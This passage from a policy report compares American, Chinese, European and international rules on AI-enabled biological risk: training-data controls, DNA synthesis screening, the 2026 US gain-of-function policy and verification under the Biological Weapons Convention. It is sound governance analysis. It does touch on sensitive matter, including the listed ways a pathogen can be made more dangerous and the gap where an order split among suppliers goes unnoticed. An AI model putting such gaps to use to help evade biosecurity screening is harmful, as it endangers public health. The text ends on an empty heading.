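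A national rule cannot close this gap, but it could delay the release of the riskiest models and give vaccine makers and DNA suppliers time to prepare. The other two places to act do not depend on controlling the finished model.

### Restricting the most sensitive data

Controls on training data could limit harmful uses of AI, because a model cannot easily learn what its data do not contain. In February 2025, scientists met at Asilomar in California, fifty years after a conference there on the safety of genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI. Some of them later proposed five "biosecurity data levels", modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle germs (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*; Black, Webster and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*).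 Data at level 0 would stay open to everyone, and each higher level would add further controls.

Scientists and their funders would classify new data, and archives would check who downloads the sensitive part. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the scheme's designers, told Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access" but that nobody should post such data where downloads are anonymous. The controls would affect only about 1% of biological data, according to *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast from The Cognitive Revolution on which she appeared.

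Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. The developers of the Evo and ESM model families left out data such as the sequences of viruses that infect humans. The podcast reports that their models then did much worse at dangerous tasks but kept their useful abilities. Each company currently guesses for itself what to exclude because, as Pannu points out, there is no expert-backed guidance.

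*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, is more doubtful. It says developers can't feasibly pick out in advance the data points that would teach a model to make a virus more harmful while keeping those that help to make a vaccine safer, so they would have to exclude "large swaths of data". This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because all the viruses that infect humans are a small share of biological data but most of what a vaccine researcher cares about. Tiered access is meant to solve this by letting such researchers apply for the data, with some delay and paperwork.

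The scheme would not cover data that are already public. Axios notes that others could take a model trained without the risky data and train it further on copies they find online. Data levels would also do little about chatbots, which learn from scientific papers as well as databases. They would also need international agreement from the start. The main public archives of genetic sequences, in the United States, Europe and Japan, exchange their contents every day, so one of them could not restrict a file effectively unless the other two did the same. The proposal is therefore best suited to new data, which can be classified before they are shared.

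### Screening DNA orders

Synthesis screening works the same way whether a design came from a chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook, which is its main advantage over the other options. A supplier that has doubts about a sequence or a customer can delay or refuse the order.

American rules for screening synthetic DNA and RNA began as voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers with federal life-science money will then have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.

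To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. It must use software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, confirm who its customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution.

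Screening is still voluntary for suppliers that serve only privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. These customers may buy from anyone, so such suppliers have little reason to pay for checks. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes suppliers will screen everyone anyway, but warns that someone could split an order among several suppliers, none of whom would see all of it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy does not cover machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering any (王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

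AI-designed sequences have also exposed weaknesses in the screening software, which its makers have since updated. From 13 October 2026, the 2024 framework was supposed to make suppliers check what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. Eleven days before that deadline, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared. The new policy makes NIST responsible for defining dangerous sequences. NIST already supplies a monthly test of 1,000 sequences, which it began in August 2025. Suppliers should flag 200 of them and pass another 200, and the rest are not scored (NIST). But NIST's new duties depend on money that Congress has not guaranteed, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that it will have enough.

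NTI wants Congress to extend the requirement to all suppliers and has asked it to merge two bipartisan bills that would do so. Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds this work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants criminals to be unable to tell which suppliers are lax. This last aim conflicts somewhat with the American system of certification, because honest buyers need to know which suppliers qualify.

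### How do American, Chinese and European rules compare?

None of the three yet requires every DNA supplier to screen orders. The European Union goes furthest on testing models, although its rules suit chatbots better than biological models.

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | No federal duty to test for biological risk before release | Security assessment for public chatbot services, mainly about prohibited content | Developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce serious risks, including biological ones |
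| Screening DNA orders | A condition of federal life-science funding, fully in force from October 2027 | Voluntary | Voluntary; the European Commission proposed a legal duty in December 2025 |
| Open-weight models | Legal | Legal, and the government promotes them | Legal, but testing duties still apply to the most capable general models |

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to do a wide range of tasks, so a model that only designs proteins would probably not qualify, however dangerous those proteins might be. The Commission's screening proposal, part of a draft Biotech Act, is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

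Some of the largest Chinese suppliers of synthetic DNA already screen orders. In 2017, BGI joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to check orders and customers. GenScript is also a member. The consortium is funded by members' fees and cannot inspect or punish anyone. China's Biosecurity Law requires officials to monitor the trade in organisms, toxins and equipment that terrorists could use. ChinaTalk suggests that the government could interpret this as a basis for compulsory screening, but the government has not yet done so.

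### What did Chinese, American and Russian bodies recommend?

Experts from rival countries have found it fairly easy to agree on the general direction. INHR, a non-profit group with an office in Geneva, and the American think tank CNAS run a dialogue on military AI that includes Chinese and American participants. The dialogue led to a working group on biology in 2024. In December 2025 INHR published 20 recommendations endorsed by 14 organisations, including Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security, St Petersburg State University in Russia and the United Services Institution of India.

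The recommendations cover only dangers that could have global consequences. Governments should routinely require safety tests for these dangers and build their own teams to probe models for them. They should also set screening policies for DNA suppliers, customers and the makers of benchtop machines. Each government should name one office as its contact point for other governments. The document also recommends that governments share information about threats and that a scientific body advise members of the Biological Weapons Convention on AI.

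The recommendations use softer wording on subjects that divide governments, which are asked to "consider" when limits on open models might be appropriate and to "engage in international dialogues" about possible agreements. No government has signed the recommendations, and no large AI company has endorsed them. The recommendations do show that Chinese and Russian institutions can publicly support compulsory testing and screening, and they give those countries' governments a text to start from. Chinese and American experts also supported compulsory screening in their joint statement on biosecurity.

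### Should the United States and China both require screening?

ChinaTalk makes the fullest case for requiring DNA suppliers in both China and the United States to screen orders. About 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, so under an American rule alone, a determined customer could still try many suppliers elsewhere. Firms with roughly 80% of global capacity already screen voluntarily, so a legal duty would mostly affect firms that don't. It would also slow biotechnology very little, because ordering DNA takes days while developing a drug takes years. China may find the customer checks easier, since it already verifies the identity of most of its population.

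ChinaTalk suggests that the two governments could each pass their own law, without needing a treaty, based on a short common list of what to screen, the minimum length to screen, and what to ask customers. Each could then publish how many orders its suppliers had checked. Neither would lose by going first, because each wants to prevent an epidemic on its own territory whatever the other does. ChinaTalk would also keep the subject out of the Biological Weapons Convention and the World Health Organization, where it could get caught up in old disputes about inspection.

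Some Americans expect market pressure to spread gene synthesis screening without China's agreement. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that Chinese suppliers would follow American rules to keep American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also sees access to the American market as a way to spread screening abroad, and lists parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. But this pressure works only on suppliers that want to sell to Americans, not on those that serve only customers in China or a third country. Washington is also turning some Chinese business away. A law of December 2025 requires the director of national intelligence to stop American spy agencies from buying synthetic DNA products from certain Chinese suppliers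 (Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 3334e–1*).

Parallel laws are the more promising route, and of all the measures for biology they require the least of either government. They would leave an important gap, because if a customer divides an order between a Chinese supplier and an American one, neither supplier can recognise the divided order without information from the other. Closing the gap would require the two countries to share the names of suspicious customers, but ChinaTalk itself expects both to prefer dealing with their own suspicious customers in private.

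## How would a standard treat gain-of-function research that uses AI?

Rules on gain-of-function research take effect when a scientist plans an experiment and applies for funding, which is earlier than DNA screening, which takes effect when someone orders the material. The American policy of 20 July 2026 is one of the few national texts that deal with AI in this field, and anyone drafting an international standard would have to decide what to copy from it.

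### Why do scientists make pathogens more dangerous?

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between mammals. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but almost all of them had caught it from birds. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could adapt to spread between people, and which genetic changes would be warning signs that it was adapting.

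The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) sets out the dispute over this research. Supporters argue that viruses mutate constantly, so scientists who know which mutations matter can recognise a dangerous strain early and decide which vaccines to stockpile. Some also hope to find drugs that work against whole families of viruses. Critics reply that these experiments do not lead to new vaccines or treatments, and that an escaped or stolen virus could start the pandemic the researchers hoped to prevent. Publishing the results adds to the danger because others could repeat the work.

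Neither side can settle the matter by calculating the risk, because they would need to know how often pathogens escape from laboratories, and no single body in the United States collects those figures. Some critics therefore propose an ethical test, under which scientists may do such an experiment only if no safer method would bring the same benefit.

AI may make that test harder to pass. Researchers have already used computer-designed spike proteins instead of altered viruses to anticipate COVID-19 variants. But a spike protein can't show how well a whole virus would spread from one animal to another, so AI will probably replace only some of the experiments.

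### How did the American rules develop?

The flu researchers stopped work voluntarily until January 2013, and the US government issued new rules the next month, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. In October 2014, after several unrelated accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for selected experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. Officials sent 18 letters to 14 institutions identifying the projects they thought the pause covered. Guidance in 2017 replaced the pause with a special review for experiments likely to produce a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen. The Department of Health and Human Services was the only agency to set up such a review, according to the Congressional Research Service.

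Whether the US rules covered a project depended largely on how they defined gain of function. The United States had funded a project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of several bat coronaviruses, and the hybrids could infect human cells. Some critics thought the 2014 pause should have covered it. Others disagreed, because the original virus could already infect human cells, so the hybrids had gained no new function. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, reportedly decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 review applied.

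In May 2024 the Biden administration merged the rules on potential pandemic pathogens with those on other dual-use research. More studies would need special review than before, though fewer than under a draft from the previous year (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). The new policy also barred federal funding for both kinds of research in China and six other countries (West and Bohn, *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, 2025). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long asked for tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

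The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The next month NIH ended its support for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research in countries of concern and suspended its support for the rest. The replacement appeared more than ten months late.

### What does the July 2026 policy prohibit?

An experiment has to meet two conditions to count as DGOF research. It must aim at, achieve or carry a "substantial risk" of at least one of seven outcomes:

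- The biological agent becomes more harmful.
- It weakens a useful immune response or makes a vaccine less effective.
- It resists treatment or evades detection.
- It becomes more stable or spreads more easily.
- It infects different species or different tissues.
- People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
- An eradicated or extinct agent exists again.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and lost trade in an important farm product.

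The second condition matters because plenty of harmless work meets the first. A vaccine maker that adapts a weakened flu virus to grow in hens' eggs arguably changes which species the virus infects, but nobody expects this to cause a crisis.

Earlier American rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. The test in the new policy depends on what an experiment could lead to, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, a summary for American scientific societies. The test can therefore cover an unlisted organism, including one that an AI model designed. It also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life.

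A second category, "potential DGOF research", covers work that could potentially have the same outcomes and the same serious consequences. Experts must expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The government may fund this work after a review:

1. The lead scientist declares in writing whether the project meets either definition.
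2. If it may do so, the scientist and a committee of at least five specialists at the same institution make a first comparison of risks and benefits.
3. If a federal agency is considering the project for funding, they write a full assessment and a plan that changes the experiment so that no DGOF research takes place.
4. A single independent body, which serves the whole government, recommends whether to fund it, normally within 90 days. The agency then decides.

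The independent body can finish in 30 days if the work is needed in a declared emergency or is critical to national security. Each year it may check up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work was not dangerous. If an experiment unexpectedly turns out to be DGOF research, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

Separately, federal money may not pay for life sciences research in a country of concern, or for research anywhere else outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. This ban applies regardless of how dangerous the research is. In other countries, agencies may fund work that could pose a threat only after assessing the threat and the local institution's ability to oversee the research.

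The U.S. government also "encourages global cessation of DGOF research regardless of funding source", but the policy proposes no treaty, deadline or forum. An official press release called on international partners to join the effort. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson took this as a message to Europe, where he sees little discussion of the subject.

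### How does the policy treat AI?

The policy exempts computer work, so a team can use federal money even to design "novel forms of biological agents", unless an entity of concern is involved. The usual tests apply once the team proposes to make the agent. A White House group will monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

Suppose a university team with federal funding wants to protect stored potatoes from a bacterium that rots them. It uses an AI model to redesign a virus so that it kills more strains of the bacterium. The virus can infect only bacteria, not people, animals or plants. The table shows how the policy would treat four versions of the project, assuming the government names China as a country of concern.

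| Version | Federal funding | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only, in the United States | Allowed | Nobody proposes to make the virus |
| Computer only, with a partner working in China | Prohibited | The exemption for computer work ends when an entity of concern is involved |
| Laboratory in the United States | Allowed once the lead scientist has declared it safe | The virus infects more strains, which is arguably a listed outcome, but serious harm to society is very unlikely |
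| Laboratory in China | Prohibited | The location alone |

The American laboratory version of the project would need the independent review if experts saw a real chance that the virus would also kill useful soil bacteria and damage farming. This would be true whether or not an AI model had designed the virus.

The computer project with a Chinese partner is harder to judge. A Chinese scientist working in the team's American laboratory would not make the project ineligible, because the ban covers research in a country of concern or by listed people and institutions outside the United States. The rule is less clear if the partner is in China and pays its own costs. NIH's 2025 suspension expressly included unfunded collaborations, but the 2026 policy leaves the point to later guidance. Cobb says the ban applies to "covered research" with entities of concern, which might leave harmless projects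 like this one outside it, but the policy's own table applies the ban to life sciences research in general.

Whether the US government can fund research depends more on the country where it is done than on how dangerous it is. Federal money could not support research on a potato virus in a Chinese laboratory, but it could support an American team that designed a dangerous agent on a computer and had no plan to make it. The US policy has two aims, preventing accidents and keeping American research away from rivals. An international standard could adopt only the first, because China would not accept a rule that treated research as unacceptable just for being done in China.

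### Is China on the list of entities of concern?

The Director of National Intelligence and three cabinet secretaries had until 17 November 2026 to draw up the list and publish it "as appropriate", but they had apparently not published it by the end of that month. The 24 November version of *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, still advised researchers to watch for guidance from the agencies and repeated NIH's position that suspended projects remain paused until that guidance exists. The policy allows 120 days for the guidance in one place and 180 in another, and the longer period ends in mid-January 2027.

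China will almost certainly be on the list. NIH named China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela as countries of concern under the 2024 policy, and Trump's order of May 2025 also gave China as an example. But the two Chinese results in the table are predictions until the list appears.

Other American lists serve different purposes, so a university would still have to check the gain-of-function policy's own list. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Names 130 Foreign Institutions in Updated Tech Transfer Watch List* reports that in July the Pentagon named 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran that it considers a risk to federally funded research. The Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) explains that another law gives the White House budget office until 18 December to name "biotechnology companies of concern".

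### Is the definition too broad or too narrow?

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) thinks the federal policy is too broad and that stopping the listed kinds of research will weaken the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins believes the administration intends to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious diseases.

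Some supporters of tighter rules are also uneasy about the wording, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). It quotes Lipsitch, who had liked the clarity of the 2024 policy, as telling *Science* that officials could apply the new one in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive." Scientists had made a similar complaint about Trump's order in May 2025, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

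The policy's weakest point is the line between prohibited experiments and those that need review. An experiment with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome is ineligible, while one with a "non-trivial likelihood" goes to the reviewers. The policy defines only the second phrase, so two competent committees could easily classify the same experiment differently. An institution that wrongly certifies its compliance may lose its funding and face a claim under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government (Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*). Cautious universities may therefore drop useful projects that the reviewers would have approved.

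Opponents of gain-of-function research make the opposite complaint. The blogger Fleetwood objects in *New Trump Admin Policy Permits Gain-of-Function Experiment Funding Under New Definition* that taxpayers will continue to fund potentially dangerous experiments and the computer design of new agents. He is right about the computer design but overstates the point about experiments, because the plan for an approved project must change the experiment to keep it from becoming DGOF research.

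The administration has responded to critics who call the policy too broad by saying that it does not prohibit essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) also promises to work closely with researchers on the guidance. The administration has offered monitoring for AI but has not offered any limits on it.

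Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, defended the policy in *The Wall Street Journal* by comparing it with the first nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. He wrote that the physicist Enrico Fermi went ahead only after calculating that there was no chance of blowing up the city, and that biologists should take the same care. But Fermi could work from measurements of his materials, while biologists have no comparable way to calculate what an altered virus will do, so the wording of the definition matters a great deal.

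Wain-Hobson defends the definition as familiar because most of the seven outcomes come from the "Fink report", which an American scientific committee published in 2004. He is right about the source, but the committee proposed its list to help choose experiments for review, whereas the administration uses the outcomes to define what it won't fund. The critics of the wording have the better case for now, though worked examples in the guidance could address much of it.

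### What do China's rules cover?

China regulates the organism and the laboratory, regardless of who funds the work. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, classifies biotechnology research as high, medium or low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk research, and they must get approval for it or register it. Individuals may not set up laboratories to work on pathogens.

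More detailed regulations date from 2004, the year SARS escaped from a laboratory in Beijing. They divide pathogens into four classes and laboratories into four safety levels. An experiment on a highly dangerous pathogen needs a high-level laboratory and approval from the provincial or national health or agriculture authorities. Scientists also need approval to work on a pathogen that is new to China or that the authorities have declared eradicated.

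Chinese law has no separate ban on gain-of-function research. A scientist who wanted to make a listed pathogen more dangerous would need permission because the pathogen is listed, and officials could refuse, but they have no published equivalent of the seven American outcomes. Work on the potato virus would not need the approvals for dangerous pathogens, so the version of that work that the US government would refuse to fund would probably be legal in China with Chinese money.

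An organism designed by AI may not fit any class on a list of known pathogens, but the risk levels in China's Biosecurity Law could still cover it. Ethics rules in force since December 2023 also require outside experts to do a second review before scientists synthesise new species that could greatly affect human health. Neither the law nor the ethics rules clearly cover a dangerous design that exists only on a computer.

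Wolinetz (2024), a former senior NIH official, told the US Senate that the US arguably had "the most rigorous system of oversight of pathogen research in the world". American reviews may be the most rigorous, but China's rules apply to more of the people who do the research.

### What do the WHO and the Pandemic Agreement require?

The World Health Organization (WHO) offers advice that countries don't have to follow. Its 2022 framework for the responsible use of the life sciences recommends that governments, funders, institutions and journals look for dual-use risks at every stage from proposal to publication. Its 2024 guidance on laboratory biosecurity covers the risks of genetically modifying pathogens and of AI. Neither document bans any type of experiment.

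WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It needs 60 ratifications to take effect and will bind only the states that ratify it. It calls on governments to manage biological risks in laboratories to prevent accidental releases and misuse, but leaves the methods to national law. It does not define or restrict gain-of-function research.

The United States stopped taking part in the negotiations in January 2025 and left the WHO a year later, while China supported the agreement. The American government wants DGOF research to cease worldwide, but it has left the obvious organisation for negotiating that. American agencies could still choose to copy a WHO definition, but American officials would have no part in writing it.

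### What would an international rule have to add?

A shared definition would need to combine the American and Chinese approaches. A list is quick to apply and leaves officials little to argue about, but it will miss an organism that nobody has made before. A test based on outcomes can cover that organism, but it leads to more disagreement. A rule on pathogens could use both, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Such a rule could require approval for any of the seven outcomes in a short list of dangerous organisms, and a case-by-case judgement for everything else.

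Governments would also have to agree whether a medical benefit can ever justify such an experiment. The American text is ambiguous. It begins by ruling out research whose benefits do not outweigh its risks "in any circumstance", but under a footnote to the definition, scientists are to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. A Chinese official reading the footnote could reasonably conclude that the ban has exceptions.

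The policy leaves a large gap because it does not bind companies without federal funding. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

The University of Florida's *July 2026 United States Government (USG) Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences* interprets the policy as requiring compliance for all research at a federally funded institution, whoever pays. Such an institution must look for privately funded DGOF research and report it every year. But the government only "strongly" encourages it to have procedures for stopping that research, so a donor could apparently still pay for an experiment that the government would refuse to fund.

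Licensing would close the gap more simply. Canada has required a licence for work with most human pathogens since 2015, regardless of who funds it, and China's approvals work similarly. The United States already controls work with a list of especially dangerous germs and toxins in this way, in both private and public laboratories. It could extend that system to the seven outcomes, though this would take new regulations and probably a new law.

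Computer-made designs raise the question of when review should happen. If an American team uses federal money to design an agent on a computer and publishes the design, and a privately funded laboratory in another country then makes the agent, neither has broken the American policy. An international rule could require anyone making an agent to have the design reviewed first, wherever it came from. Funders could also ask computational teams to have their designs for listed pathogens checked before publication. This would fit the American definition of serious consequences, which already includes the release of dangerous information.

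Reviewers would have to judge the whole batch of designs that a laboratory plans to make, and ask what the team built the model to look for. Reviewing designs one at a time would not work well, because AI models can produce thousands, most of which fail, and nobody can be sure beforehand which ones. In the Stanford and Arc Institute project, about one design in twenty worked. If each of 50 designs has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 92%, even though a single design with those odds might not seem to carry a substantial risk.

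## Could anyone check that states comply?

A country's own reviewers can ask its scientists what they plan to make, but a foreign government has to rely on its inspectors, satellites and informants. How much these can reveal differs a great deal between weapons, AI models and laboratories.

### What could an inspector observe?

An inspector can count drones, examine their warheads and watch a trial. But whether a drone needs a person's approval to attack depends on its software, which the owner can replace after the visit. Inspectors could detect a replacement by recording the program's digital fingerprint on one visit and checking it on the next. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole program, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. However, a harmless software fix changes it too, and inspectors would need to be sure that the weapon runs the program its owner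 showed them.

Armed forces could instead keep evidence of how they used the weapon. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested keeping a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered in every attack. A treaty body would hold only a digital fingerprint of the record, and the government would open the record if an incident led to an inquiry. The government could then show that a person had been in control without revealing how the weapon finds its targets, but only for attacks it had recorded.

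Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and weeks or months of work, which is hard to hide completely. The finished model is only a file of numbers, and an inspector can't tell what it learned from or what it can do by reading them, so the inspector has to test it. If a company runs the model on its own computers, inspectors could send it test requests to see whether the safeguards work, but they can't do this for copies of an open-weight model that people run at home.

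Vaccine work and weapons work can look the same in a laboratory. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists increasingly think true verification of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) may be impossible. This is too pessimistic if verification means collecting evidence rather than proof. Inspectors could check, for example, whether a stock is much larger than the declared vaccine work needs, and whether the records match the contents of the freezers.

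Gain-of-function research is slightly easier to judge once inspectors are inside the right building, because they could compare the organisms there with the plan that reviewers approved, without needing to know what the scientists intended. Companies' duties are easier still to check. To find out whether a country's DNA suppliers screen their orders, a testing body could order harmless sequences that suppliers ought to question and count how many suppliers question them.

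### How much would inspections reveal?

Inspections can expose trade secrets, as American officials objected in 2001. A military laboratory that lists the germs it works on can also reveal which ones its vaccines don't yet cover. Honest governments therefore have reasons to refuse inspections, which makes it difficult to infer guilt from a refusal.

Inspections of chemical plants protect the host's secrets through "managed access". The host may cover equipment, switch off screens and limit where inspectors take samples, but must make a reasonable effort to answer their concerns in another way. Each restriction still leaves some doubt about whether the host is complying.

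Nuclear scientists have developed the information barrier, a sealed instrument that measures a warhead and shows only a green or red light. Britain and Norway built and tested one together. It works because the two sides can agree beforehand on a measurement that identifies a warhead, whereas no single measurement identifies a biological weapon. The idea may suit AI models better than biology. A sealed computer could test a model for dangerous abilities and release only the score, without giving inspectors a copy of the model. Both governments would have to trust the computer, so they would probably have to build it together.

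NTI proposes a gentler procedure for biology, based on the Joint External Evaluations, in which foreign experts review how well a country could handle an epidemic. The country invites them, so a visit implies no accusation. Under NTI's proposal, reviewers would learn whether a government enforces its own laws, but the government would not show them a secret programme.

### What has the BWC Working Group agreed?

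BWC members returned to verification in December 2022, 21 years after the United States rejected the draft protocol. They set up a Working Group to develop measures to strengthen the treaty, "including possible legally-binding measures". The group's seven subjects include verification, scientific developments and help for poorer countries, and it has met for 15 days a year since 2023. It decides by consensus and reports to the treaty's next review conference, in 2027.

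#### The verification text

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the chair's text from October, leaves the development of an inspection system to another working group, which members would create. That group would consider compulsory declarations, site visits, remote checks, investigations of suspected violations and possibly a new organisation. The methods should produce "credible evidence of compliance or non-compliance" without harming national security or intellectual property. The draft also encourages members to hold practice inspections with industry. These could be the most useful part in the short term, because they would show how many secrets a visit exposes.

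Delegates agree that the new group should exist but have argued about what it may consider. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), a report on the February session, describes an American proposal to limit verification to the treaty's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted to include Article X, on sharing biology for peaceful purposes, and others pointed out that further articles also contain bans, such as the one on helping anyone else get these weapons. The American proposal would give inspectors a clearer job, because they cannot tell from visiting a laboratory whether a rich country has shared enough technology. But it would leave out the ban on helping others get weapons, which inspectors could at least partly check.

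According to a United Nations transcript, the delegates settled part of this argument on 21 August 2026 by adopting three short paragraphs drafted by a Dutch diplomat. Under these paragraphs, which follow the structure of Article I, the new group would discuss prohibited activities, then agents and toxins and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. The day before, the same diplomat had still listed whether the measures could be legally binding among the difficulties.

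#### The science advisory mechanism

The BWC has no scientific body to tell members how technologies such as AI affect the convention. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the August session by pointing to recent reports of AI-designed viruses. The planned mechanism would have a Review Group that reports to members every year, a smaller Reporting Committee, and temporary groups on particular subjects. Each review conference would receive a compilation of five years' reports. The scientists would advise members but have no power to inspect anything.

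Members have long agreed that these scientists should speak for themselves and not for their governments, but they have not agreed on how to guarantee this. Canada said in February that it does not normally pay for other states' representatives to attend meetings, and that it would look at the whole text before deciding whether the experts were independent (United Nations (2026)). In August, delegates asked what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest. That same week, only the United States did not join a consensus on wording about the experts' geographical balance.

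#### How close is the group to finishing?

The chair measures progress by the share of the draft that delegates have agreed on. It was about half in December 2025 (CBW Events, 2025) and 70% in February 2026. By the end of the August session it had reached 93.5%, including text that delegates had accepted only in informal meetings. The figure was 98.2% when disputed text in square brackets was also counted (United Nations). Meyer compared the work to climbing the Himalayas, where the last steps are the problem.

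These percentages are based on word count, so they don't reflect how important each phrase is. One unresolved phrase, "by consensus", would determine whether a single government can block the work of the new bodies. Agreement on the rest is provisional, because delegations can withdraw their consent to any paragraph if they can't agree on the whole report.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. The two countries' ministers had met a week before the August session and promised to cooperate more closely on the BWC. Russia made its agreement on the science mechanism conditional on the consensus rule. It also opposed letting the annual meeting of members fill vacancies on the Reporting Committee, and pressed its earlier proposal that states declare their military laboratories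 abroad. Iran wanted the text on cooperation treated as one package. It also insisted the text say that a new advisory group "will" report on cooperation, while the United States wanted "may".

The August record suggests that the United States also belongs on the list. Its delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in the verification text. It also opposed letting non-members of the BWC, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for poorer countries, and did not make clear why. Every other delegation that spoke on the point wanted more donors. American, Iranian and Russian diplomats also took part in older disputes over trade restrictions and a Chinese-backed code of conduct for scientists.

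The group's tenth and last session is due on 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to talk privately about using a different forum. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 an obvious choice. But that treaty bans only the use of biological weapons, so it could support investigations of an attack but not inspections of a laboratory. Even if the December session succeeds, under the draft, the new verification group would report to the review conference after next, in about 2032.

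### Do Washington and Beijing want a binding protocol?

China has said so more clearly. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) that China regrets the failure of the earlier negotiations and has told the Working Group that a verification mechanism is "the most effective way to ensure compliance and build mutual trust". China wants the group's discussions to prepare for restarting multilateral negotiations. The ministry adds that China has filed the BWC's voluntary yearly reports since 1989.

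American policy is less clear. *U.S. Approach to the Working Group* (2023) opens with President Joe Biden's promise to strengthen the BWC "to deter state biological warfare capabilities", but the promise does not mention inspections. President Donald Trump's administration has used the word "verification" more freely than its predecessors. In December 2025 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called for measures that lead to "effective verification". He did not say that they should be binding, and his diplomats' objection in August suggests that the United States does not want them to be.

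Some delegates argue that verification cannot work unless it is binding, because a state with something to hide would decline it. Others reply that voluntary measures could supplement a core of binding rules. The second approach would be easier for the United States to accept. It also fits the American suggestion that AI could improve the voluntary reports, with or without inspections.

China gives up little at present by supporting a protocol. Any protocol would also need American and Russian consent, so Beijing can support one without preparing for inspectors, and the ministry's summary gives no details of what inspectors could see in a Chinese laboratory. This doesn't show that China is insincere. If China offered a few of its own sites for practice inspections, it would be easier to judge both its support and American claims that such visits reveal too much.

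### What is the American AI verification system?

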